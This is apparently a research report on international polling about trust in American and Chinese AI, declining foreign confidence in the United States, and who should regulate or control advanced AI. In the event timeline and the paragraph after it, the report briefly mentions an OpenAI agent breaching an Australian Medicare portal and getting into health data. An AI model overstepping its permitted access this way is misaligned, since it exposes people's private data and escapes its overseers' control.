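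Trust in American products also grew in a year when, according to Miner, views of the United States worsened. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Morning Consult reports a change. It rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 5 in France, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia.

At least part of the decline in trust in ChatGPT in Canada and Australia must concern ChatGPT itself, because anger at the US government should also have lowered trust in Gemini, another American model. In Australia, net trust in Gemini rose by 3 points while net trust in ChatGPT fell by more than 6. In Canada, net trust in Gemini rose slightly while ChatGPT's fell by 3 points.

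Laughlin's only figures on a Chinese product are Americans' opinions of DeepSeek, whose chatbot became famous worldwide in early 2025. The table shows Americans' answers about four AI brands in March and April 2026. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 |
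| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 |

Americans trust DeepSeek less than the three American brands, but two-thirds have no opinion of it. Among those who do, half trust it, compared with 58% for OpenAI. The gap is surprisingly small given how often American politicians describe Chinese AI as a threat. Elon Musk's American company xAI has lower net trust than DeepSeek. These figures cover only Americans, so they don't show how DeepSeek would compare in Jakarta or Lagos, where attitudes to China are quite different.

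Americans also trust ChatGPT (plus 18) more than OpenAI, the company that makes it (plus 9). Some of this gap may be because fewer people have an opinion of OpenAI, which pulls its score towards zero. But if people can judge a product separately from its maker, they can also judge it separately from the government of the maker's home country.

### Does the country of origin cause the difference?

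Public First asked about countries and Morning Consult asked about products. Neither survey told respondents which country a product came from, so neither can show how much trust an AI system gains or loses because it is American or Chinese. A Kenyan who trusts ChatGPT more than DeepSeek may prefer American companies, or she may have used ChatGPT and never tried DeepSeek.

A survey experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the stated country of origin. Researchers would describe the same AI system to everyone, such as a chatbot that helps nurses interpret test results, and keep its accuracy, price and privacy policy the same. They would tell one random group that an American company built it, tell a second group that a Chinese company did, and tell a third group nothing about its origin. Each person would then say whether their local hospital should use it.

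Because respondents are assigned a description at random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If, for example, 55% approved of the "American" system, 42% of the "Chinese" one and 58% of the one with no stated origin, the American label would have a 13-point advantage over the Chinese label. But it would also appear to lower approval by 3 points compared with stating no origin, so both labels would seem to reduce approval, the American one by less. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 4 points, so the survey could establish the 13-point gap but not the 3-point one.

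Polls that compare only America with China can show that people prefer American AI to Chinese AI, but not whether they would rather have AI from neither. Public First's respondents trusted their own country's models most and Japan's next, which suggests that many would prefer neither.

An experiment like this would still understate the effect of the American label, because some people who aren't told the system's country will assume it is American, like the best-known chatbots. The label might also matter much less after six months of use than it does in a survey, since people learn about real products from friends, advertisements and their own mistakes.

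### People use models that they distrust

The Next Web reports that most people outside the United States who told Public First they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Since 19% distrusted American models, fewer than 10% both distrusted them and used none of the three chatbots. Some of those people may avoid all chatbots.

The distrust may still have been sincere. Someone may think that OpenAI would misuse their medical history but see no harm in asking ChatGPT about photosynthesis. Others may use Gemini because their employer pays for it, or use American models because they think they are the best available, even if they dislike the companies that make them.

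Americans show a similar gap between trust and use, so foreign control can't be the only cause. The share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin. In a survey of 1,048 US adults in May 2026, 63% said they trusted AI only a little or not at all, up from 56% the previous August. Americans mostly use American chatbots. All seven on Pew Research Center's list from February 2026 are American, and ChatGPT is by far the most widely used, at 44% of adults.

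Usage figures are poor evidence that people abroad trust American AI, and better evidence that distrust alone rarely makes people stop using a product. Polls do not show how many would switch to an equally good model from their own country, but Public First's results on trust suggest that many would at least consider it.

More than three-quarters of respondents also told Public First that it was important to keep their data inside their own country. That is easy to agree with when the question mentions no drawback, and the figure would probably be lower if people were asked whether they would pay 20% more or accept a weaker model in return. The preference is also not specifically about the United States, since storing data at home would keep it out of China as well.

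Storing data locally would not protect users from losing access to an American model, because the US government could still order the company to switch it off. People who want local storage may be thinking only about privacy, not about who controls the model. Governments that pursue digital sovereignty, meaning control over the data, computing and AI services their countries depend on, have to deal with both privacy and access.

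### Why the three measures disagree

People use different kinds of evidence to judge which country leads in AI, whether to trust an AI product, and whether to trust a government. They get their idea of who is ahead mostly from the news. They can trust ChatGPT because it has given them hundreds of helpful answers, whatever they think of the United States. Few people abroad have dealt with American regulators, so their opinions of those regulators depend more on politics.

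The table covers the 12 foreign countries with data on all three measures. It combines Public First's results on which country is ahead, Morning Consult's 2026 figures for ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center's 2025 figures on trust in the United States to regulate AI.

| Country | Seen as ahead | Net trust in ChatGPT | Net trust in the US to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | China | +80 | +68 |
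| India | US | +73 | +47 |
| Indonesia | China | +55 | +21 |
| South Africa | China | +50 | +15 |
| Japan | US | +21 | +9 |
| Brazil | China | +56 | −10 |
| United Kingdom | China | +11 | −11 |
| Poland | China | +21 | −15 |
| Canada | China | +3 | −23 |
| Germany | China | +22 | −23 |
| Mexico | China | +48 | −36 |
| France | China | +20 | −50 |

People's views on which country is ahead in AI are a poor guide to which country they trust. Nigerians see China as ahead, yet no other public in the table trusts either ChatGPT or American regulation more than they do. People can think a country is ahead without trusting its intentions. A Pole who believes that China has the most powerful AI may worry about China for that reason.

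Trust in ChatGPT and trust in American regulation are more closely related. Across the 20 foreign countries covered by both Morning Consult and Pew, the rank correlation between net trust in each is about 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that both measures put the countries in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. India and Nigeria rank highest on both. The largest exceptions are Mexico and Turkey, where ChatGPT is fairly popular but trust in American regulation is very low.

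ChatGPT scores higher in all 20 countries. Part of the gap is an artifact, because brands tend to get positive scores and the surveys were a year apart. But these factors are unlikely to explain all of the 84-point gap in Mexico, since the gap in Nigeria is only 12 points. Mexicans seem to object specifically to the US government, and that objection doesn't extend to the chatbot.

The ranking of the two powers can also change. American models ranked above Chinese ones in Public First's poll, but The News International reported that China ranked above the United States in the middle-income countries where Pew asked about regulation in 2026. A person could hold both views if she thought that American companies make safer products but the Chinese government controls its companies more firmly.

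People can like ChatGPT and distrust the US government partly because the government plays no visible part when they use it. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 made the government's power over American models much more obvious, and if the government ran an AGI directly, there would be no separate company to trust. Morning Consult surveys people every day, so its later data could show whether trust in American products fell after the order, and whether it fell most in countries like Mexico, where the product had been much more popular than the government.

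## How has confidence in the United States changed since 2025?

Foreign opinion of the United States has fallen steeply since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and most of the publics that Pew surveys now like China better. Based on the national results in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026), the median share with a favourable opinion of the United States across the same 24 foreign countries was 54% in 2024, 49% in 2025 and just under 39% in 2026. Pew also asked about trust in American AI regulation in these 24 countries in 2025. About two-thirds of the fall came after that survey, so its figures for trust in the US may well be too high now.

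### China overtakes the United States

Pew surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries and territories between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In the median country, 37% had a favourable opinion of the United States and 57% an unfavourable one. More people had a favourable opinion of China than of the US in 25 of the 36 (Tang, 2026, *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump*). The US led in six, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, and neither country had a clear lead in the other five. Pew has tracked these opinions for roughly 20 years and had never before found China significantly ahead.

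The fall came in two waves, which hit different countries. The table gives the share with a favourable opinion of the United States.

| Country | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change 2024–25 | Change 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 61% | 29% | 40% | −32 | +11 |
| Sweden | 47% | 19% | 19% | −28 | 0 |
| Poland | 77% | 55% | 49% | −22 | −6 |
| Canada | 54% | 34% | 33% | −20 | −1 |
| Germany | 49% | 33% | 27% | −16 | −6 |
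| South Korea | 77% | 61% | 45% | −16 | −16 |
| Italy | 56% | 47% | 31% | −9 | −16 |
| Indonesia | 57% | 48% | 29% | −9 | −19 |
| South Africa | 49% | 50% | 35% | +1 | −15 |
| Nigeria | 72% | 78% | 63% | +6 | −15 |
| Turkey | 18% | 25% | 13% | +7 | −12 |

In the first year, the United States lost goodwill mostly among its neighbours and allies. In the second, it also lost goodwill in countries where opinion of the US had hardly changed after Trump's return, or had even improved. South Korea is the only one of the 24 countries with a double-digit fall in both years.

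The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 probably explains some of the second wave. In every country, most or all of the 2026 interviews took place after the war began. A regression by Wike and colleagues suggested that opinion of the US worsened in some countries as the war went on. In Nigeria, favourable views of the US fell from 73% to 36% among Muslims, while 82% of Christians still viewed it favourably. The drop among Muslims is large enough to account for the whole national fall.

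The war is not the only cause. Laura Silver, one of the Pew researchers, told Tang that Trump's demands for control of Greenland, the American raid that captured Venezuela's leader and the US handling of the war in Gaza had also hurt confidence in the United States. She thinks China has gained because memories of the pandemic have faded and because it looks better next to the United States.

### Canada and South Korea, year by year

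Most Canadians and South Koreans liked the United States in 2023. Fewer than half in each country do now, though opinion declined differently in the two countries.

In Canada, 57% had a favourable opinion of the US in 2023 and 54% in 2024. The figure then fell to 34% in 2025 and barely changed in 2026, at 33%. Favourable opinion of China rose from 14% in 2023 to match that of the US in 2025, then reached 44% in 2026, Miner reports. Nearly all of the change over the past year was in how Canadians see China. Perhaps the third of Canadians who still like the United States are unlikely to change their minds, since they have already lived through the tariffs.

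The share of South Koreans with a favourable view of the United States fell from 77% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, according to Pew surveys. It had been 89% in 2022 and 79% in 2023. The 2026 figure is the lowest Pew has recorded in South Korea, but it is too close to the previous low of 46%, in May 2003, to call a difference. Most South Koreans still viewed the US favourably for most of Trump's first term, with the share between 74% and 80% from 2017 to 2019. Their confidence in Trump fell from 33% to 22% between 2025 and 2026, while their confidence in China's leader, Xi Jinping, rose from 15% to 25%.

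South Koreans still prefer the United States to China, and 57% call the US a reliable partner. In 2025, 58% supported American AI regulation, one of the highest shares outside the US. If Pew repeats that question, South Korea would be a good place to ask it first, because opinion of the US has changed so much there since 2025.

### The questions closest to legitimacy

Pew also asked four questions that are more relevant than favourability to what people might want from a country that controlled an AGI: whether the US takes the interests of countries like the respondent's into account, whether it is a reliable partner, whether its government respects the personal freedoms of its people, and whether it interferes in other countries. The table covers the first three.

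| Country | Considers our interests, 2023 → 2026 | Reliable partner, 2022 → 2026 | Respects its people's freedoms, 2021 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% → 8% | 83% → 31% | 61% → 27% |
| Canada | 37% → 18% | 83% → 35% | 60% → 34% |
| Germany | 60% → 23% | 83% → 39% | 62% → 34% |
| United Kingdom | 49% → 26% | 82% → 49% | 58% → 40% |
| Australia | 40% → 13% | 79% → 37% | 57% → 33% |
| South Korea | 38% → 21% | 83% → 57% | 76% → 51% |
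| Japan | 50% → 27% | 76% → 59% | 59% → 61% |

The question about interests is probably the most relevant, because a Swede who thinks Washington ignores Sweden in its foreign policy has little reason to expect better treatment from an American AGI. Across the 36 countries, a median of 32% say the US considers the interests of countries like theirs. The share has fallen since 2023 in 19 of the 22 countries with earlier data, with the largest drop in Poland, from 67% to 22%. Majorities still say yes in the Philippines, Kenya, Israel, Nigeria and Sri Lanka. In Hungary the share rose from 15% to 35%, probably because Viktor Orbán's government got on badly with Joe Biden's administration and well with Trump's.

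Belief that the United States considers other countries' interests was low in some friendly countries even before Trump returned to office. In 2023, 79% of South Koreans had a favourable opinion of the United States, but only 38% thought it considered their country's interests. At least 41% therefore liked the US without saying that it considered their country's interests, so favourability overstates how far South Koreans trusted it to look after them.

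Reliability matters because a country that depends on an American AGI needs to know that it won't lose access. Since 2022, the share of people who call the US reliable has fallen by 52 points in Sweden and 48 in Canada. These falls start from an unusually high level, probably because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and allies were glad of American support. In 2021, only 62% of Swedes and 58% of South Koreans called the US reliable. Since then, the share has fallen by 31 points in Sweden and hardly changed in South Korea.

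Across the 36 countries, a median of 39% say the US government respects its people's freedoms, and 56% say it does not. The question bears only indirectly on how the US treats foreigners, but people who think the government violates the freedoms of its own citizens, who can at least vote it out, are unlikely to expect restraint abroad. The US has long done better than China on this question, although Miner finds that the gap is shrinking. In Mexico, 35% say China respects its people's freedoms and only 20% say the US does.

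In a Pew survey of 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the US interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% who said this about China. Among Americans, 83% say their country interferes. Some people evidently don't mind. In Kenya, 77% say the US interferes and 68% say it takes the interests of countries like theirs into account, so at least 45% must believe both. The results are almost the same in the Philippines, where people who worry about Chinese ships may well want the US to interfere.

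None of the four questions is about whether the United States has a right to its power. A low score on interests or reliability is decent evidence that people would doubt that right, but a high score is weaker evidence that they would accept it. For example, 87% of Israelis consider the US reliable, but they could still want Israel to decide for itself how to use AI.

### Do other polls agree?

Other pollsters also find a large fall in confidence since 2024. They disagree with Pew about how the current level compares with earlier lows and whether China has overtaken the United States.

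The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, surveyed 2,013 adults in March 2026. *Lowy Institute Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026) reports that 31% trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, the lowest share in the poll's history. The share was 56% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, so most of the fall in Australia came in the first year, as it did in Canada. Trust in China rose from 20% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, when the American lead was 3 points, down from 53 in 2022.

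A 3-point lead could be chance. It is still slightly better for the United States than Pew's result, since Australia is not one of the six countries where Pew found the US ahead. But the two polls ask different questions, and the two powers score low and close together in both, so which one ranks higher in Australia doesn't mean much.

Lowy found that 68% of Australians have little or no trust in the US to act responsibly, but 73% say the US alliance is important to Australia's security, so at least 41% hold both views. These people want American protection even though they don't trust the US, which is close to what Weber described as submitting for lack of an acceptable alternative. If foreign publics came to accept a US-controlled AGI, many people might do so for the same reason, without trusting the US.

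In 2025, Gallup asked people in over 130 countries whether they approved of the leadership of major powers, including the United States and China. Median approval of US leadership fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, while approval of China's rose from 32% to 36%. Approval of US leadership fell more among America's NATO allies, by 14 points to 21%, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*.

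Gallup has recorded approval of the United States this low before. It was 30% in both the first and last years of Trump's first term, according to an account of Gallup's findings in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. But disapproval is now 48%, the highest Gallup has recorded. More people now have an opinion of American leadership, and the newer opinions are mostly bad. Gallup also found China ahead of the United States a year before Pew did, which may be because the two asked different questions or because Gallup surveyed more countries.

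In the Rockefeller Foundation's survey from July and August 2026, 39% of people across 34 countries were comfortable with the United States taking a leading role in world affairs, compared with 37% for China and 60% for Canada, which ranked first (Shalal, 2026, *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions*). The survey is only partly comparable with Pew's because the pollster included the United States and China among the countries polled and filled quotas in each country, according to Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey.

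The Rockefeller survey is also poor evidence of a trend because, as Shalal points out, the foundation hadn't asked this question in 2025. Comfort with American leadership could have risen since then, and the survey would not show it. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, nevertheless reported a decline, and a vice president of the foundation spoke of "a deep erosion in global leadership" for the United States.

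Mexico is the most puzzling case. Pew found that favourable opinion of the US had risen by 11 points there, the only improvement among the 24 countries it surveyed. In a Rockefeller Foundation poll a few months later, 58% of Mexicans called the US a major threat, one of the highest shares in any country. Mexicans could hold both views, since many have family in the US but its government is unpredictable. Alternatively, opinion may have worsened again between the two surveys.

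### Two earlier falls and recoveries

The United States has been this unpopular before and recovered, once after George W. Bush left office and once after Trump's first term. The table gives the share of people with a favourable opinion of the country in Pew's surveys from 2008 (Bush's last year), 2009 (Barack Obama's first), summer 2020 (under Trump) and spring 2021 (under Biden).

| Country | 2002 | 2008 | 2009 | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
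|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 63% | 42% | 74% | 31% | 65% | 27% |
| Germany | 61% | 31% | 64% | 26% | 59% | 27% |
| Spain | – | 33% | 58% | 40% | 62% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 75% | 53% | 69% | 41% | 64% | 41% |
| Japan | 72% | 50% | 60% | 42% | 71% | 50% |
| South Korea | 53% | 70% | 78% | 59% | 76% | 45% |

In France and Germany, both recoveries exceeded 30 points within a year. Part of the second came before Biden took office. Pew polled France, Germany and the UK again in autumn 2020, around the time of the American election, and found that the US had already gained 19 points in France, 14 in Germany and 10 in the UK. A change of policy can't have produced those gains. The French and Germans were presumably relieved to see Trump go.

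In some countries, a change of president did not bring a large rise in favorable views of the United States. Only 12% of Turks had a favorable view in 2008 and 15% in 2009, and the figure has not risen above 30% in any Pew survey since 2002, whoever was president.

### Is it only about Trump?

Opinion of the United States has twice recovered after a change of president, in many countries and by similar amounts, which is the best evidence that the present fall is a reaction to the president. A popular successor could therefore probably win back much of the lost favourability within a year. Lowy's finding that 51% of Australians want their country to keep its distance "under President Trump" fits this explanation, as does the continued support for the alliance.

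One reason to doubt a full recovery is that part of the decline happened before Trump returned. In France, favourable opinion of the United States fell by 19 points under Biden, between 2021 and 2024, and by another 19 points after that. Opinion also worsened in Germany and Canada in Biden's last two years. Trump's return made the decline much steeper, but his departure wouldn't necessarily reverse the earlier part.

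People also seem less able to separate Trump from the US than they once were. The table compares the shares of people who had confidence in him and who had a favourable opinion of the US in three years of his presidencies.

| Country | Trump, 2017 | US, 2017 | Trump, 2020 | US, 2020 | Trump, 2026 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 22% | 43% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 33% |
| France | 13% | 46% | 10% | 31% | 15% | 27% |
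| Germany | 11% | 35% | 10% | 26% | 16% | 27% |
| Sweden | 10% | 45% | 15% | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 22% | 50% | 19% | 41% | 26% | 41% |
| Japan | 24% | 57% | 25% | 42% | 25% | 50% |
| South Korea | 16% | 74% | 17% | 59% | 22% | 45% |

South Koreans have slightly more confidence in Trump now than they had in 2017, but their opinion of the United States is 29 points lower. All seven countries show the same pattern, although the fall is smaller in most of them. These figures suggest that opinion of the US doesn't depend only on opinion of Trump.

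The comparison with 2020 is less worrying for the United States. The pandemic had damaged its reputation by then, and opinion of it in Canada, Germany and the UK was about the same as today, but its reputation recovered in 2021. The US is now at least 10 points less popular than in summer 2020, with similar confidence in Trump, in only four of the countries Pew polled then (Italy, South Korea, Spain and Sweden). A lasting change looks most likely in those four.

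The strongest evidence of lasting damage concerns whether people think the US government respects its people's personal freedoms. In 2013, 80% of the French, 81% of Germans and 75% of Canadians said it did. The shares fell after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance and again under Trump. By 2021 they had recovered only to 61%, 62% and 60%, even though favourable opinion of the United States in all three countries was back to roughly its 2013 level or above it. In Japan, South Korea, Spain and the UK, favourable opinion also recovered while belief in American freedoms did not fully recover.

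Trust in the United States recovered only partly in Australia too. The Lowy Institute's *Trust in the United States* (2026) shows that it fell from 83% in 2011 to 51% in 2020, then rose to 65% in 2022 under Biden, regaining less than half of the loss. Only 20% of Australians have confidence in Vice President JD Vance, about the same as for Trump.

Trump's re-election in 2024 may also have reduced foreigners' trust in the United States in a way that no later president can undo. After 2020, Germans could see his first term as an accident, but then Americans elected him again. The share of Germans who said the US considers their country's interests was 54% in 2009, 19% in 2018, 60% in 2023 and 23% in 2026. People who saw this happen might like the next president and still not want to rely on the one after that. If so, perceived reliability would recover more slowly than favourability, though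 no pollster has tested this directly.

Favourability will probably recover under a different president, but beliefs about American reliability and freedom probably won't recover fully. Because the United States might control an AGI for decades, these swings in opinion matter as much as the current low. A foreign public would have to accept American control under every president, and could not withdraw its consent whenever it disliked an election result.

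### What the surveys came too early to measure

Several important events fell between surveys or after all of them.

| Date | Survey | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Pew's 2025 interviews begin | Trump's second inauguration, shortly afterwards |
| January 2026 | | The US withdraws from 66 international organisations |
| 8 February 2026 | Pew's 2026 interviews begin | |
| 28 February 2026 | | The US and Israel attack Iran |
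| 2–15 March 2026 | Lowy's annual poll | |
| 13 May 2026 | Pew's 2026 interviews end | |
| 12 June 2026 | | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users |
| 21 July–5 August 2026 | Rockefeller Foundation survey | |
| September 2026 | | Australia learns that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal |

Because Pew began its 2025 interviews just before the inauguration, a few people may have answered while Biden was still president. If so, the 2025 figures slightly overstate confidence in the United States under Trump and slightly understate the first wave of the decline. Gallup's 2025 results came before the withdrawals and the war with Iran, so they miss much of what drove the second wave.

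Of these surveys, only the Rockefeller Foundation's took place after the order to Anthropic, and its question was about leadership in world affairs generally. In March, six months before the Australian government found out about the Medicare breach, 64% of Australians told Lowy that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points since 2024. The next Lowy poll could show whether an American company's AI getting into Australian health data has affected Australians' trust in the United States, which was already low.

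## Whom do people want to set the rules for advanced AI?

Most people want more than one body to regulate AI. In the largest survey on the subject, 76% of respondents wanted international law to regulate it and 69% wanted their own government to. In polls about trust, people usually trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust foreign powers. These surveys seldom offer control by a single foreign country as an answer, so few people have been able to give their view of it.

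### Five regulators, and people could back them all

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, and ran online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents said how far they agreed that each of five possible regulators should regulate AI.

| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
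|---|---|---|---|
| International law | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators jointly | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Companies that use or develop AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Support for international law was at least 60% in every country and reached 86% in one. But respondents could agree with as many options as they liked, and "somewhat agree" counted as agreement. The shares supporting each of the five regulators add up to 345%, so the average respondent supported about three and a half of them.

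International law's lead over national government is therefore very weak evidence of which one people would choose. At least 45% of respondents must have backed both. Suppose 100 people answered in these proportions with as little overlap as possible, so that 45 backed both, 31 backed only international law and 24 backed only their government. If everyone then had to choose one, national government would win by 69 to 31 if the 45 preferred it, and international law would win by 76 to 24 if they preferred that instead.

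Some respondents probably agreed with whatever the researchers proposed. In India, only 48% said that AI needed regulation, but at least 60% said that international law should regulate it. So at least 12% of Indian respondents supported regulation under international law without having said that AI needed regulation. This tendency to agree would inflate all five figures, but it wouldn't necessarily change their order.

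The sample may also be more internationalist than the public. Half of the respondents had a university education, and those in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than the country's population, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute.

"International law" is also a vague answer, since it doesn't specify who would write or enforce the rules. A Chilean who agrees with it might imagine United Nations inspectors, or a treaty that Chilean officials enforce. She might also accept a treaty drafted mostly in Washington, so her answer doesn't rule out American leadership. But it is harder to reconcile with orders that the US government issues alone, like the one of June 2026.

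### Who should regulate, and who can people trust to do it?

Pew Research Center asked about trust and found a different order, with people's own countries narrowly ahead of the European Union. The EU was the only international option Pew offered, so the results can't show whether people trust a global body more or less than their own government. None of the surveys described here asked about the United Nations by name.

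People can support international rules for AI while doubting that anyone will make them work. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an older overview of public opinion, found general support for international governance but only low to moderate trust in companies and governments to manage AI well.

Making people choose one answer changes the results again. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The seven possible answers were:

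- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. That is probably right for many people, since the survey had no "not sure" option. But people with the strong opinion that nobody should be trusted with such powerful systems would have given the same answer. These two groups would react very differently to anyone controlling an AGI.

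| Survey | Question | Could people back several? | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | Who should regulate AI? | Yes | International law (76%) |
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries | Whom do you trust to regulate AI effectively? | Yes | Own country (median 55%) |
| Sargent and colleagues, US only | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | No | None of the above |

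The only survey that made people choose was American, so it can't show how Germans or Indians would have chosen. It does suggest that people can still favor international control when they have to choose, even in the country with the most to lose from sharing power over AI. But "multinational partnership" is nearly as vague as "international law". It could mean a body open to every country, or the United States with a few allies.

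Americans who worry mostly about the technology lean towards international control, while those who worry mostly about China lean towards the US government. In a statistical model, each extra point on a ten-point scale of how much people valued monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14%. People in Japan or South Korea may divide similarly, but fear of China could just as easily lead them to prefer their own governments as the American one.

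Support for regulation also looks weaker when a survey weighs it against the benefits of AI. In a survey by Ipsos and Google that Stanford HAI includes, 58% of people across 21 countries thought advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI was more important than protecting affected industries through regulation, while 41% thought the reverse. The share favouring advances through AI was 70% in South Korea, 67% in Japan, 54% in the UK and 52% in Canada. This doesn't contradict the large majorities for regulation in other polls, because people may want safety rules but have little interest in protecting industries. It does show how easily the choice of question can change the level of support a poll finds.

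The Collective Intelligence Project, which consults people around the world in rounds called Global Dialogues, has looked more at the conditions people attach to AI. One round covered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, people may embrace these agents if human judgment remains part of the process, the system is transparent, and users have some recourse when things go wrong. The eighth round, described in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, was about how to share the wealth that AI creates.

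These conditions could matter more to people than who the regulator is. A British company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 could complain to Anthropic, but Anthropic hadn't made the decision. Someone who cares mainly about recourse might object to that whether the order came from Washington, Brussels or London. The Global Dialogues findings are about agents, though, so applying them to countries is a guess.

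### How far people trust their own governments

Ipsos (2025) asked 23,216 adults under 75 in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. It interviewed them online between 21 March and 4 April 2025.

| Country | Trust own government | Distrust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| India | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Average of 30 countries | 54% | 37% | 9% |
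| Germany | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| South Korea | 46% | 47% | 6% |
| Canada | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Great Britain | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Japan | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| United States | 31% | 58% | 11% |

The 2026 AI Index repeats these results, including the 81% for Singapore and 31% for the United States, so its figures come from the same survey and are a year older than its publication date suggests. Stanford HAI also says that trust in the Chinese government was "consistently" the lowest in Pew's survey. This overstates the result, because people in several countries trusted China more than the United States.

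People who distrust their own governments don't seem to look to the United States instead. Across the 20 foreign countries that both Ipsos and Pew surveyed in 2025, the rank correlation between trust in one's own government and trust in the United States to regulate AI is close to zero. Hungarians have little trust in their own government and a fair amount in the United States, but the French have little in either. In Mexico, 67% trust the Mexican government to regulate AI and 24% trust the United States. These figures compare countries, so individuals who distrust their own governments could still be more likely to trust the United States.

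Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from trusting it to run AI. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, at least half of Argentines and Colombians had low confidence in their governments to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Yet Ipsos found that 61% of Argentines and 66% of Colombians trusted their governments to regulate AI responsibly. The surveys were months apart and used different samples, but the gap makes sense, because someone may be happy for a health ministry to inspect hospitals' AI systems and still object strongly to the police using one.

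If the US government ran an AGI, it would be both the operator and the regulator. Even people abroad who trust the US to regulate AI might therefore object to such a system, and Pew's question on regulation would not measure that objection.

People might prefer a company to run advanced AI. In advanced economies, 64% of people had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 58% for their national governments. In emerging economies, the figures were 84% and 65%. The examples of companies included China's Huawei and Tencent as well as OpenAI and Google, so the answers don't measure confidence in American firms alone.

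Ipsos concluded the opposite, that more people trust governments than companies, but it compared trust in them to do different jobs. It found that 54% trusted their government to regulate AI, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. People may reasonably think companies are better at building AI and that someone else should make the rules about personal data.

### What Americans' distrust means for American leadership

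Americans' trust in their own government is the lowest of the 30 countries. The one-point difference from Japan could be due to chance, but clearly more Americans distrust their government (58%) than trust it (31%).

Pew surveyed Americans at about the same time and found them much more evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% distrusting it. One likely reason for the difference is that Ipsos asked about the government, while Pew asked about the country, which people can interpret more broadly. Pew also offered "some" trust as an answer, which people with mild doubts could easily choose.

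If the wording explains the difference, people in other countries might also have expressed less trust had Pew asked about the US government instead of "the United States".

At least half of Americans had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, according to a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey whose interviews ended just before Donald Trump's second inauguration. Many of them were presumably thinking about the incoming president, but Joe Biden was still in office, so Trump's return doesn't fully explain Americans' distrust.

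Stanford HAI reports a survey across all 50 states in which 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far. Much of Americans' distrust of the government may therefore come from people who expect it to do too little, rather than from people who want it to leave AI alone.

Foreigners should arguably take this distrust seriously, because American voters have the most experience of their government and the most power over it, and most of them don't trust it even to regulate AI. Their distrust weakens the argument that American leadership is safe because voters in a democracy will stop the government from misusing an AGI. Canadians have less reason to feel safe than Americans do, since they can't vote in American elections.

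The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because a suspicious public may be a better check on a government than a contented one. In Singapore, 81% trust the government on AI, but the same party has governed since before independence, so this trust may reflect the country's politics as much as its regulators. Americans' answers also depend on which party is in power, and people in other countries, such as Canada, may discount them as partisan.

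Eight of the 24 foreign publics in Pew's 2025 survey, including those of India, Israel and South Korea, trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Americans did. So Americans' doubts are poor evidence that people abroad would reject American leadership, though they do weaken one argument for it.

Low trust among Americans could still weaken US leadership in AI. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72% of Americans rated the importance of their country leading the world in AI at six out of ten or higher. But when asked to choose whom they would trust most to run advanced systems, more chose partnerships than the US government. Many Americans evidently want their country to lead in AI without wanting their government to control it. An AGI run by the US government would therefore have doubtful support at home as well as abroad, and a president who shared control with allies might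 face less public opposition than politicians expect.

### Polls that mention AGI or superintelligence

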